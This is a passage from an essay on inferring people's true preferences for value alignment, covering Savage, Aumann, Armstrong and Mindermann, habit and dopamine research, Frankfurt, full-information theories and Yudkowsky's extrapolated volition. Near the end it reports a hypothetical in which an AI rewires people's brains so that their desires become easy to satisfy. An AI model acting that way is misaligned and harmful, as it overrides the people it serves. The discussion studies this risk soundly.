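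New evidence doesn't separate them either. The forecast in the table is four times as likely if it is going to rain as if it isn't. It raises Clara's probability of rain to 0.8 and Dora's to 0.94, and both women now value the bet on rain four times as highly as the other bet. Evidence multiplies the probabilities a person already has, so Dora's extra confidence in rain still offsets her lower utility for rainy-day tickets.

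The volition calculation replaces Dora's probabilities with the true frequencies, which removes that extra confidence but leaves her utilities unchanged. Clara's volition is therefore to bet on rain, and Dora's is to bet on dry weather. If we had watched one of them make choices all her life without knowing which of the two she was, we couldn't tell which bet she wants.

There are infinitely many such pairs. We can pick any positive number for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, divide the utilities in that state by it, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Dora's numbers are 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather.

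Yudkowsky first thought that the extra pairs might be as harmless as a change of scale, which multiplies all of a person's utilities by one constant. He expected the rules of probability to remove most of the remaining freedom, though he said he was reasoning intuitively and might have the mathematics wrong. Dora's case shows that he was wrong, because her probabilities obey all the rules even though her utilities differ from Clara's by a different constant in each state.

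The objection does not apply to Fred's case, because no chance remains once we know where the diamond is. If volition means what a person would choose knowing exactly how things will turn out, Clara and Dora always agree. They disagree only under the formula, which uses frequencies. But we seldom know how things will turn out, and for most decisions frequencies are the best we can get.

We might try telling each woman that the true chance of rain is 0.7. If Dora adopts that number, she will bet on dry weather, which distinguishes her from Clara. But if she treats our statement as further evidence, her probability of rain becomes 0.9 and she bets on rain, as Clara does. To learn anything from the test, we would already have to know how she forms her beliefs.

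### The husband's bets

Dora's tastes are ordinary, since most people would rather have a swimming-pool ticket on a dry day. Savage's axioms were meant to exclude state-dependent utilities like hers, but they are conditions on preferences, and her preferences are the same as Clara's. The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only if we also assume that utility is state-independent.

The best-known example of the problem comes from the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). A man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him. In each case, the utility of $x is x if she lives.

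| Utility of $x if she dies | His actual probability of success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | It depends on the size of the stake |
| −x | 2/3 | Failure is less likely than something impossible |
| The same for every x | 1/2 | Success is certain |
| x/2 | 1/2 | Success has a probability of 2/3 |

The first husband becomes more cautious about money if his wife dies. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.1 to the operation succeeding in under an hour and 0.5 to it failing. With $100 at stake, a bet on the quick success is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and a bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With $9 at stake, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he switches to the bet on failure. The second husband gives up worldly things and would rather not have the money. Both husbands violate Savage's axioms, so we can at least tell that something is wrong.

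The other two husbands satisfy every axiom. The third cares about nothing if his wife dies, so he never bets on failure, and we would wrongly conclude that he thinks failure is impossible. The fourth would still enjoy money if his wife died, but only half as much. If the operation's true success rate is 0.4, a bet that pays a dollar on success is worth 0.4 to him, and one that pays a dollar on failure is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But if we use the state-independent utilities that Savage's method gives, we value the bets at 0.4 and 0.6 and wrongly recommend the bet on failure.

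The probabilities inferred from a person's bets can even depend on the currency used, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 150. If dollars are equally useful to her in both cases, she thinks the two rates equally likely. But she is also indifferent between winning 100 yen at the first rate and 150 yen at the second, since each is worth a dollar. If yen are equally useful to her in both cases, she must give the first rate a probability of 0.6, and this account fits all her bets as well as the first one does.

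Savage answered Aumann by describing the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that this brings back the problem of impossible options and rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance use such utility all the time.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler used the fuller descriptions in another way. In the version set out in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person has a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes combine a sum of money with a state. We might ask the fourth husband to compare two lotteries. One gives even chances of a successful operation with $50 and a failed operation with nothing. The other gives even chances of a successful operation with nothing and a failed operation with $100. He is indifferent because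 both have an expected utility of 25, so a dollar must be worth half as much to him if his wife dies. His opinion of the operation does not affect his answer because the lotteries specify the probabilities. We can then use his actual bets to work out that he thinks success and failure equally likely.

Karni and Schmeidler's method separates beliefs from values, but it needs comparisons that nobody could face as choices. For example, the husband must say how much he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "nothing and the operation has failed", but no experimenter can let him choose whether his wife survives. The method also can't be used to find out how likely the third husband thinks failure is. It shows only that he avoids betting on failure because he wouldn't care about the money if the operation failed. Baccelli concludes that no complete solution can rely on choices alone.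 If so, the volition calculation has to rely on what people say about situations they will never be in, and the evidence on self-knowledge suggests some caution about such statements.

### Wants and irrational behaviour

Dai's objection applies to people who maximize expected utility. We can infer even less from the choices of people who don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI system built to infer what a person wants from what she does. They divide the person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). They assume the system is given what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

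Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to suppose that a person's planner produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants. These explanations of why Fred asked for box A, which is empty, show how widely the possibilities vary.

| What Fred wants | How he chooses | Box to give him |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | He picks the box he thinks best, and wrongly thinks the diamond is in A | B |
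| An empty box | He picks the box he thinks best, and knows that A is empty | A |
| To ask for box A | He does whatever he wants most at that moment | A |
| Nothing | He asks for A whatever he wants | Either |
| An empty box | He picks the box he thinks worst, and wrongly thinks the diamond is in A | A |

The third row is the all-purpose utility function that fits any behaviour. The last row reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, so the two rows make the same predictions in every situation.

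A system that picks the wrong row can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, the gap between the best possible result under the person's real reward function and the result the system achieves. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the maximum under at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

We would normally reject the stranger rows because they seem contrived. Scientists who have to choose between theories that fit the data equally well usually prefer the simplest, and we can measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help:

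1. A short program can turn any pair of planner and reward function into the behaviour it produces, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. We can build the third and fourth rows directly from a description of the behaviour by adding very little, so they are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible account of a person also has to say which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and this takes extra information.
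4. So the simplest accounts include absurd ones, and the sensible account is probably not among them.

Reversing the sensible account, as in the last row, also adds almost nothing to its length. The argument is only partly formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and in some artificial languages the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the argument holds for reasonable languages, which nobody has defined precisely.

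We can still be confident that Fred wants the diamond because of what we already assume about people, for example that they seldom aim for what they think is worst. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hold that no amount of observed behaviour can establish them. They also point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions.

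### Looking inside the head

Yudkowsky's main reply to Dai was that we don't have to rely on choices alone. He wanted to look inside people's heads, find the system that produces their choices, and ask which parts of it behave like utilities and which like probabilities. He expected the parts to overlap.

Yudkowsky illustrated the separation of values from beliefs with two spinners. Spinner A is one-tenth red and spinner B is nine-tenths red. Someone can have a chocolate ice cream if A shows red or a vanilla one if B shows red, and she chooses A. If she believes what she sees, chocolate must be worth more than nine times as much to her as vanilla, compared with no ice cream. She could instead prefer vanilla but believe, for some odd reason, that B will hardly ever show red. Most people would guess that she likes chocolate. Yudkowsky expected that if we looked at her mind, we would find a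 likelihood of red for each spinner and an expected liking for each flavour, which combine to produce the choice.

The guess about chocolate is surely right, but it depends on one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, that people form beliefs about spinners by looking at them. A similar assumption could help us tell Clara from Dora. If everyone else who has seen the same evidence gives rain a probability of 0.5, the woman we are watching probably does too, and we should treat her as Clara.

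In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai again asks why human preferences divide into beliefs and values at all, and whether the division might be an accident of evolution. One suggestion in the discussion is that evolution may have given people similar starting beliefs and put most of their differences into their values, because people who start from similar beliefs can share their conclusions without passing on all their evidence. If that is right, choosing Clara's probabilities is more than a convention. But the suggestion is a guess about prehistory, and it fits poorly with subjects such as politics and religion, on which people with the same evidence disagree.

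Machina doubted that we could find values in the brain. He wrote that if someone explained a person's banana purchases by her "appetite for fruit", we wouldn't know how to look for this appetite even with a scalpel and an open brain.

Neuroscientists have since found something like it. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices while recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of a juice on offer, and others in proportion to the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. This supports Yudkowsky by suggesting that a quantity like utility exists in the brain before the choice. But the researchers worked out the values from the monkeys' choices, then looked for neurons that matched them. If a monkey's choices had left its values ambiguous, as Dora's do, the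 researchers would have needed another way to decide which neurons to look for.

### Habits

In the discussion of Dai's post, two commenters disagree about a dog that is prodded with a hot poker whenever it barks, and stops barking. One says that the dog's values have not changed and that it now believes barking leads to pain. The other replies that the experience may just have weakened the brain connections that lead to barking. In that case, the dog has neither a new belief nor a new value.

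Psychologists can test this kind of question by making a reward less attractive after an animal has learned to work for it. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets away from the lever. When these rats next had the lever, they pressed it less than the others did. No pellets came out during this test, so the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they now thought of the pellets, which psychologists call goal-directed control.

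Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing even after the pellets had made them ill. The pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on how much the rats wanted the pellets.

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a mathematical account of the difference between goal-directed action and habit. A goal-directed animal stores how likely an action is to produce each result separately from how good that result is, and multiplies the two when it chooses. A habit system stores only one number for each action, a running average of the reward that action has produced. If pressing a lever has produced a pellet half the time and a pellet is worth 1, the habit system stores 0.5. It would store the same number if every press had produced a pellet worth 0.5.

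Dai's problem also arises inside the brain. The volition calculation can correct a goal-directed rat by replacing its estimate of how often pellets come. But a habit stores only the product of probability and utility, so the calculation can't replace one and keep the other. Looking at the mechanism doesn't help separate them, although we can still ask whether the person also has goal-directed preferences about the same thing and use those.

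How much this matters depends on how much of human behaviour is habitual, and the evidence is mixed. In a 2009 study, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing as much as before. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by training them for longer. A preregistered experiment across four laboratories, led by Eva Pool and published in 2022, also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

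People may form habits but override them when they have time to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had participants practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then changed the rules. After long practice, people often pressed the old key if they had to respond very quickly, but rarely did so when they had a little longer. Habits may also depend on familiar surroundings, which laboratories lack. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, though they said they liked it less. When they watched music videos in a meeting room instead, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

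Habit is probably not the main difficulty with choices that people think about, such as whether to have an operation. Goal-directed control requires only that an action depend on how much the person now wants the result, and several processes in the brain can produce that desire.

### Wanting and liking

Since the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have argued that separate brain systems produce wanting and liking. This challenges the usual assumption that people want what they expect to like. The researchers measure liking in rats by facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

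In 1989 Berridge's group destroyed almost all of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as much as normal rats when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In a 2003 study, mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran to sugar more eagerly than other mice but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

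Mike Robinson and Berridge went further in 2013. They taught rats that whenever a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that created a strong need for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although it had only ever been followed by something disgusting. Their wanting does not seem to have come from any memory of the salt being pleasant.

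Human evidence is less direct. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble, shop or eat compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied about 3,000 patients and found such problems in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of those who weren't. The patients weren't assigned to the drugs at random, but doctors often see the compulsion fade when they reduce the dose. The patients may also have enjoyed gambling more, as well as wanting it more.

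Suppose one such patient has a decision utility of 9 for gambling and 4 for an evening at home, while his experienced utilities are 3 and 4. A bad forecast could ordinarily explain the difference, but if Berridge is right, the patient may know he won't enjoy gambling and want to do it anyway. Correcting his beliefs about the odds and his own enjoyment would then leave gambling's decision utility at 9.

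Dopamine makes healthy people want their dinner, and without it the rats wanted nothing, so the drug's role in producing the 9 doesn't show that the 9 isn't his. We can't simply use liking instead, because the woman who runs a marathon in memory of her brother may want to run it even if she hates it. Berridge also distinguishes the wanting that dopamine produces from a considered desire for a goal, and the two can conflict. We could therefore use at least three things (dopamine-driven wanting, liking or considered desire), and knowing which brain system produced each doesn't tell us which to choose.

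### Models with two selves

Economists have also modeled a person as several selves. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that each of us contains a planner, who cares about our whole life, and a series of doers, who care only about the present moment. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 model, a patient long-run self and a series of impatient short-run selves have the same tastes and differ only in how much they care about the future. The long-run self can restrain the short-run self, but this takes effort in proportion to the immediate pleasure that the short-run self gives up.

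Suppose eating a cake gives a woman 10 units of utility now but takes away 8 later, while eating fruit gives her 4 now and has no later effects. If she chooses the fruit, she gives up 6 units of immediate utility, and the self-control this takes lowers her utility by half that amount.

| | Utility now | Later effect | Cost of self-control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | −8 | 0 | 2 |
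| Fruit, with the cake on the table | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Fruit, with no cake in the house | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

She eats the cake if it is there, but she would rather not have it in the house. If the effort of resisting really makes her worse off, her volition is to eat the cake once it is on the table. If we treat the effort as a malfunction and leave it out, her volition is to have the fruit, by 4 to 2. She has no false beliefs in either case.

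Fudenberg and Levine assume that both selves have the same tastes. Under this assumption, the long-run self seems to be the one that has the utility function, because it takes account of everything. If the short-run self loved cake and the long-run self disliked it, we would again have to weigh one self against another, this time with both existing at once.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested in 2004 that some choices should not count as evidence of a person's preferences. In their model of addiction, cues such as the sight of a dealer can put a person into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. They take her real preferences to be those that guide her in the "cold" mode. If brain research could identify the hot mode independently, it would provide the kind of evidence Yudkowsky wanted.

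So far the research hasn't found two clearly separate selves. When Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2004, areas associated with emotion responded more strongly to choices that included an immediate reward, while areas associated with deliberation responded to all the choices. But Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reported in 2007 that activity in several of the same "emotional" areas tracked how much a person valued a reward, whether it was immediate or delayed. That looks more like one system that discounts the future than two competing ones. Even a clear division wouldn't show why the cold mode should decide, since people also feel love and grief in states that are far from cold.

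### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to choose among a person's conflicting motivations. People have desires about what to do, and also desires about which of those desires should move them to act. Frankfurt calls the latter second-order volitions, using "volition" in a different sense from Yudkowsky's. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it.

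This gives the volition calculation a rule for the cases that brain research left open, which is that it should use the motives the person wants to be moved by. The Parkinson's patient who is horrified by his gambling doesn't really want to gamble, even if nothing he could learn about the odds would stop him, while the marathon runner endorses her desire to run. The rule also explains why it feels natural to dismiss a craving that comes from a drug but not an appetite for dinner, even though dopamine drives both.

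In 1975 Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the others. If it needs approval from a third-order desire, that desire needs approval too, and the series never ends. Frankfurt had written that a person can stop the series by identifying decisively with one of the lower desires, but we can also ask why that decision should have authority. Watson thought that a person's values, meaning what she judges to be good, represent her point of view in a way that her desires may not.

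Sometimes we should distrust our second-order desires too. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because everyone has taught him that this is stealing. He wishes he had the strength to turn Jim in. By Frankfurt's rule he acts against what he really wants, and by Watson's he acts against his values. Yet most readers think his sympathy for Jim is the best thing about him. Many people have likewise learned to be ashamed of desires that harm nobody.

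Even when we trust second-order desires, they don't supply the numbers that the calculation needs. Suppose a smoker wants to be free of her desire for cigarettes, and a drug would probably remove it but has a small risk of serious side effects. To know whether she wants to take the drug, we have to know how much she values being free of the desire compared with her health. She could wholeheartedly want to be free of it and still be unwilling to take much of a risk.

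### Whether there is a rational agent inside

All of these proposals are ways to find a consistent set of preferences beneath a person's habits, cravings and mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that such a set may not exist. They criticised a common method in behavioural economics, which they call preference purification. Economists who use it identify the errors in a person's choices, remove them, and treat what is left as her true preferences. Infante and colleagues say that this method assumes an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

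They test the assumption on a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front. Suppose a woman takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. The purifier says that she has a true preference between cake and fruit, and that the display interferes with it. The argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. Her true preferences are those she would have if she made no errors, so imagine someone with her tastes and feelings but with unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control.
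2. This flawless reasoner knows everything about the cake, the fruit and the effects of the display.
3. Seeing the cake at the front may still make her feel more like eating cake, and that feeling is neither a false belief nor a mistake in logic.
4. So removing every error may leave preferences that still depend on the display.

The third step is the most important. Purifiers could reply that where the cake stands is irrelevant, and that a rational person would ignore it. But if her appetite for cake is a good reason to choose it, and the display changes that appetite, then the display is relevant to her. We could still rule it out on the ground that preferences ought to be consistent, but that would be our own standard rather than one we had discovered in her.

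Lichtenstein and Slovic claim that people often construct their preferences when asked. Infante and colleagues go further, arguing that even someone who reasons well, with perfect information and unlimited time, might not always construct the same preferences, because reasoning has to start from the desires that a person happens to have at the time.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists can correct people's choices without believing in an inner agent. A doctor has enough reason to work out what a confused patient would choose with a clear head if that choice is likely to be better for the patient than the confused one. The doctor needn't think that a clear-headed version of the patient already exists somewhere in the patient's brain.

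Hausman seems to be right about large mistakes. Fred would be better off with the diamond whether or not he has a complete utility function, because on every plausible account of his motives he prefers it to an empty box. The cafeteria is different, because the manager has to put something at the front and the corrections don't favour either dish. If someone opened the customer's head, as Yudkowsky proposed, they would find desires for both cake and fruit, each of which grows when she sees that food.

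## What remains of the volition calculation

The volition calculation corrects Fred's beliefs about the boxes but not his forecast of how much he would like the diamond. An obvious repair is to ask what Fred would want if he had no false beliefs, even about his own feelings. Philosophers had already developed this idea as a theory of what is good for a person.

### The fully informed adviser

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Someone who would love pineapple may also not want it because he has never tasted it.

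Richard Brandt's solution, in a 1979 book, was to count only the desires that would survive if a person thought about all the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. But vivid thoughts can destroy a desire without correcting any mistake. Allan Gibbard's example is a diner who would lose his wish to eat in company if he kept picturing what was going on in the other guests' stomachs. Velleman added in 1988 that we can picture the same fact in several ways, each with a different effect on our desires, so Brandt's test may have no single result.

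Peter Railton's 1986 version introduces an adviser, who is the person's own fully informed self. As Shemmer (2011) puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. The adviser chooses for his less informed self because their needs differ. Someone who knows everything has no use for a map but would want his lost counterpart to have one. Railton's own example is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk. His fully informed self knows that milk would make him worse, and wants him to want clear fluids instead.

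This repair removes the errors people make in predicting their own tastes. It also works for goods that interact, because the adviser can rank whole lives without adding up their parts. But it still requires that there be one ranking to find and that the adviser know what all those lives would be like.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. Suppose the adviser must compare life in an Amish village with life as a city banker. As with parenthood, descriptions may not tell the adviser what either life is like. The adviser could live one life and then the other, but village life feels different to someone who remembers the city. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders, and the adviser's ranking may depend on the order. We could instead wipe the adviser's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. But the adviser must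 then judge with some set of tastes, and it isn't clear whether they should be the villager's, the banker's or those of somebody new.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the common view that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. She objects that appreciating a life can require a particular character. A shy person and a gregarious one get different things out of a party, and nobody can be both. If an adviser combined the two, the person who needed advice might not see why this stranger's opinion should matter to them.

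The adviser's values may also differ. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits we idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". An adviser who remembered thousands of marriages might care very little about any one of them. Sobel even suggests that the adviser might see her ordinary life as we see life after severe brain damage, and wish her ordinary self dead.

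Defenders could reply that the adviser needs only the facts that bear on the choice. This works for the traveller, who needs one fact about milk, but the facts relevant to choosing a career or deciding whether to have a child include what the experience is like. Shemmer adds that an informed self can't reasonably want me to want something unless I could rationally come to want it, so the advice depends on what that self could reliably tell me. We can tell Fred about box B in one sentence, but a parent may be unable to tell a childless woman what she would need to know.

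### Why informed desires should have authority

In 2005 David Enoch asked why idealized desires should count for more than actual ones. We trust a sober witness to an accident more than a drunk one because what happened doesn't depend on what either says, and sober people are better at noticing it. But the theories Enoch criticized hold that a thing is good for a person because she would desire it, so there is no independent fact about her good for informed desires to detect. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealize mainly to avoid counterexamples such as the doomed marriage.

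Sobel replied that information can matter even if it detects nothing. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available to her. When she learns the facts, her attitude is then directed at the marriage she can actually have. This seems right, but it supports requiring much less than full information. It gives no authority to other changes the adviser undergoes while becoming informed, such as growing tired of marriage after a thousand lives.

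If people already defer to their better-informed selves, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes, the authority of those selves seems to come from an actual desire to act on correct information. Someone who would rather make her own mistakes may not have that desire. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that it is attractive to tie a person's good to her own motivations because otherwise it is unclear why she should take an interest in it. This advantage weakens the more we change her to obtain the adviser.

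Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's view, compares working out what is right to counting apples. A person can miscount by the standard of the procedure she is trying to follow, so a cleverer version of her would tell her something about the apples. The comparison answers Enoch only if deliberation has one correct result, as counting does, and there is a way to distinguish good arguments from other things that change people's minds, such as a spinning pattern that interferes with the brain.

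On this account, taking a pill that makes murder seem right doesn't make murder right, because a person's mind before the pill sets the standard. That is sensible for the pill, but under the same rule a childless woman's present mind sets the standard for judging parenthood, and L. A. Paul raised the question of whether it should.

### From wanting to deciding

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend theories of this kind as a starting point for giving goals to a very powerful AI. They warn against simply telling it to satisfy human desires. People's preferences are incoherent, so no possible world would satisfy them all, and it might be easier for the AI to rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

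Yudkowsky had tried to avoid this outcome in his message of June 2004. He wrote that the naive plan is to transfer the human utility function to the AI. That is safer than telling the AI to satisfy whatever utility functions people have, which would give it a reason to replace those functions with ones that are easier to satisfy. But humans have no utility function in the strict sense, so he proposed treating a person as a process that produces decisions, and asking what extrapolated humankind would decide instead of what it would want.

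Applied to one person, this means modelling her whole mind, giving the model the facts and seeing what decision results. Someone who makes Allais's choices has no ordinary utility function, but she still makes decisions. We also no longer have to separate her beliefs from her values. This avoids Dai's objection as long as two people who always make the same choices also respond in the same way to the facts we give them.

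The difficulty is that the model's decision depends on how it is run. The students who priced a keyboard after looking at their social security numbers would have decided differently with different digits, and the cafeteria's customer chooses cake or fruit depending on how the food is displayed. Whoever runs the model has to choose the wording, the order of the facts and the time allowed for thought. A decision process always gives an answer, even when the person has no settled preference. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to formally define the step from a decision process to something like a utility function.

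### Spread, muddle and distance

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He describes what can go wrong with the answer using three quantities he calls ad hoc.

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself.
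- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Spread alone does not necessarily prevent the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a woman will want a banana tomorrow. If having one is worth 4 to her when she wants it and −1 when she doesn't, its expected utility is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so we should buy her one.

Muddle is a worse problem for the volition calculation. In Yudkowsky's example, a person won't want a banana if they get one, but will complain if they don't. These made-up utilities fit the description.

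| What she gets | Utility of a banana to her then | Utility of no banana to her then | What she then wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana | 0 | 1 | No banana |
| No banana | 3 | 0 | A banana |

If we try to give her what she will want once she has it, both options fail. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because she will be dissatisfied with either result. More facts don't help either, since she may already know exactly how she will react.

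We could compare the two disappointments, 1 and 3, and give her the banana, but this requires a common scale for two possible later selves, as Pettigrew's weighting did. Or we could ask her today which disappointment she would rather have. If she has no view, there is no volition to find. If she has one, her present ranking decides the answer, but we then ignore her later regret, which was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for saying that Fred wants box B.

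Even Fred can be muddled. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but is still indignant when box A turns out to be empty.

Distance matters most when the extrapolation changes more than a few beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, meaning that Fred would need a long education before he agreed.

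The conclusion about Steve is surely right, but it relies on Fred's wish to be a better person, and the same wish would lead Huckleberry Finn to turn Jim in. If we extrapolate further, until Huck learns that what everyone taught him about slavery is false, we get a better answer that is also more distant. A more distant answer is therefore harder to check, but not necessarily more likely to be wrong.

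### Acting only where extrapolations agree

Yudkowsky advises human helpers to defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's volitions and too fond of interfering. An AI could extrapolate further, but he thinks that when spread and muddle are too great, it should leave the problem alone, ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

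For humankind as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed acting only where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing about something specific. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not a reason to fill everyone's life with them.

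He soon doubted these rules and, before finishing the essay, moved them out of the core of the proposal, because requiring wide agreement could make it too hard to improve on whatever the programmers had built first. Acting only on agreement therefore favours the starting point, though it may look neutral.

### Rankings that choices never contradict

Economists face a similar problem when they assess policies for people whose choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep only the part of a person's ranking that her choices never contradict. Roughly, she unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. We can apply this without a theory of her true preferences and without assuming an inner rational agent.

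The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose she unambiguously chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. If we offered her all three, she would have to choose one, but she couldn't choose y with x available, z with y available, or x with z available.

Broome's Maurice, whose preferences are circular, chooses home over Rome, Rome over the mountains, and the mountains over home. If he stays at home when all three are possible, he has chosen home with the mountains available, so we drop the ranking of the mountains over home. His other two rankings survive. (We can't combine them to rank home over the mountains, because he chooses the mountains when those are the only two options.)

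The criterion also doesn't need the independence axiom. Someone who chooses A over B and D over C in Allais's problem violates the axiom, but she hasn't contradicted herself about either pair, so we keep both rankings.

We lose much more when preferences depend on the date. The present-biased woman gives all later dollars a weight of 0.7. Today she chooses any sum above $100 in week 5 over $100 in week 4. In week 4 she does so only if the later sum is above about $143, because 0.7 × 143 is roughly 100. The criterion therefore doesn't rank $100 in week 4 against any sum between $100 and $143 in week 5. The average weight found for money is 0.938, which narrows the gap to between $100 and about $107, but the gap is wider for non-monetary rewards.

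Noise is a further difficulty. Suppose someone has a fixed preference between two kidney patients but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a rate within the range Keswani and colleagues found. If we ask her six times and her errors are independent, the chance that she never contradicts herself is 0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶, or about 53%. If we ask twenty times, it is about 12%. Collecting more evidence therefore leaves us with fewer rankings, even though her preference is clear.

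Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules choice, and admit that it isn't "universally discerning". *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues that useful theories of behaviour generally assume a good deal of underlying coherence, so the criterion can still rank many options. This is plausible for someone whose weight on later money is 0.938, but it doesn't help with the cafeteria customer, whose choices leave cake and fruit unranked.

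Applied literally to Fred, the criterion also gives the wrong answer. He asks for box A when he could have box B, and would do so whenever he made the same guess. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, and the natural one is to discard choices people make when they misunderstand their options. In the choices that remain, Fred knows where the diamond is and picks box B. So the criterion still needs the volition calculation's first step, correcting the person's beliefs, but it adds a rule for recognizing when the corrected choices give no answer.

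### Changing preferences in AI alignment

Most researchers who try to align AI with human values still start from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and 79% never said what values are. They also classified 53% as treating values as static, but this figure is unreliable because two readers of the same paper agreed on that question only 51% of the time. The sample started from four influential works, mostly on training AI with human feedback, so it probably exaggerates how common these assumptions are across the field.

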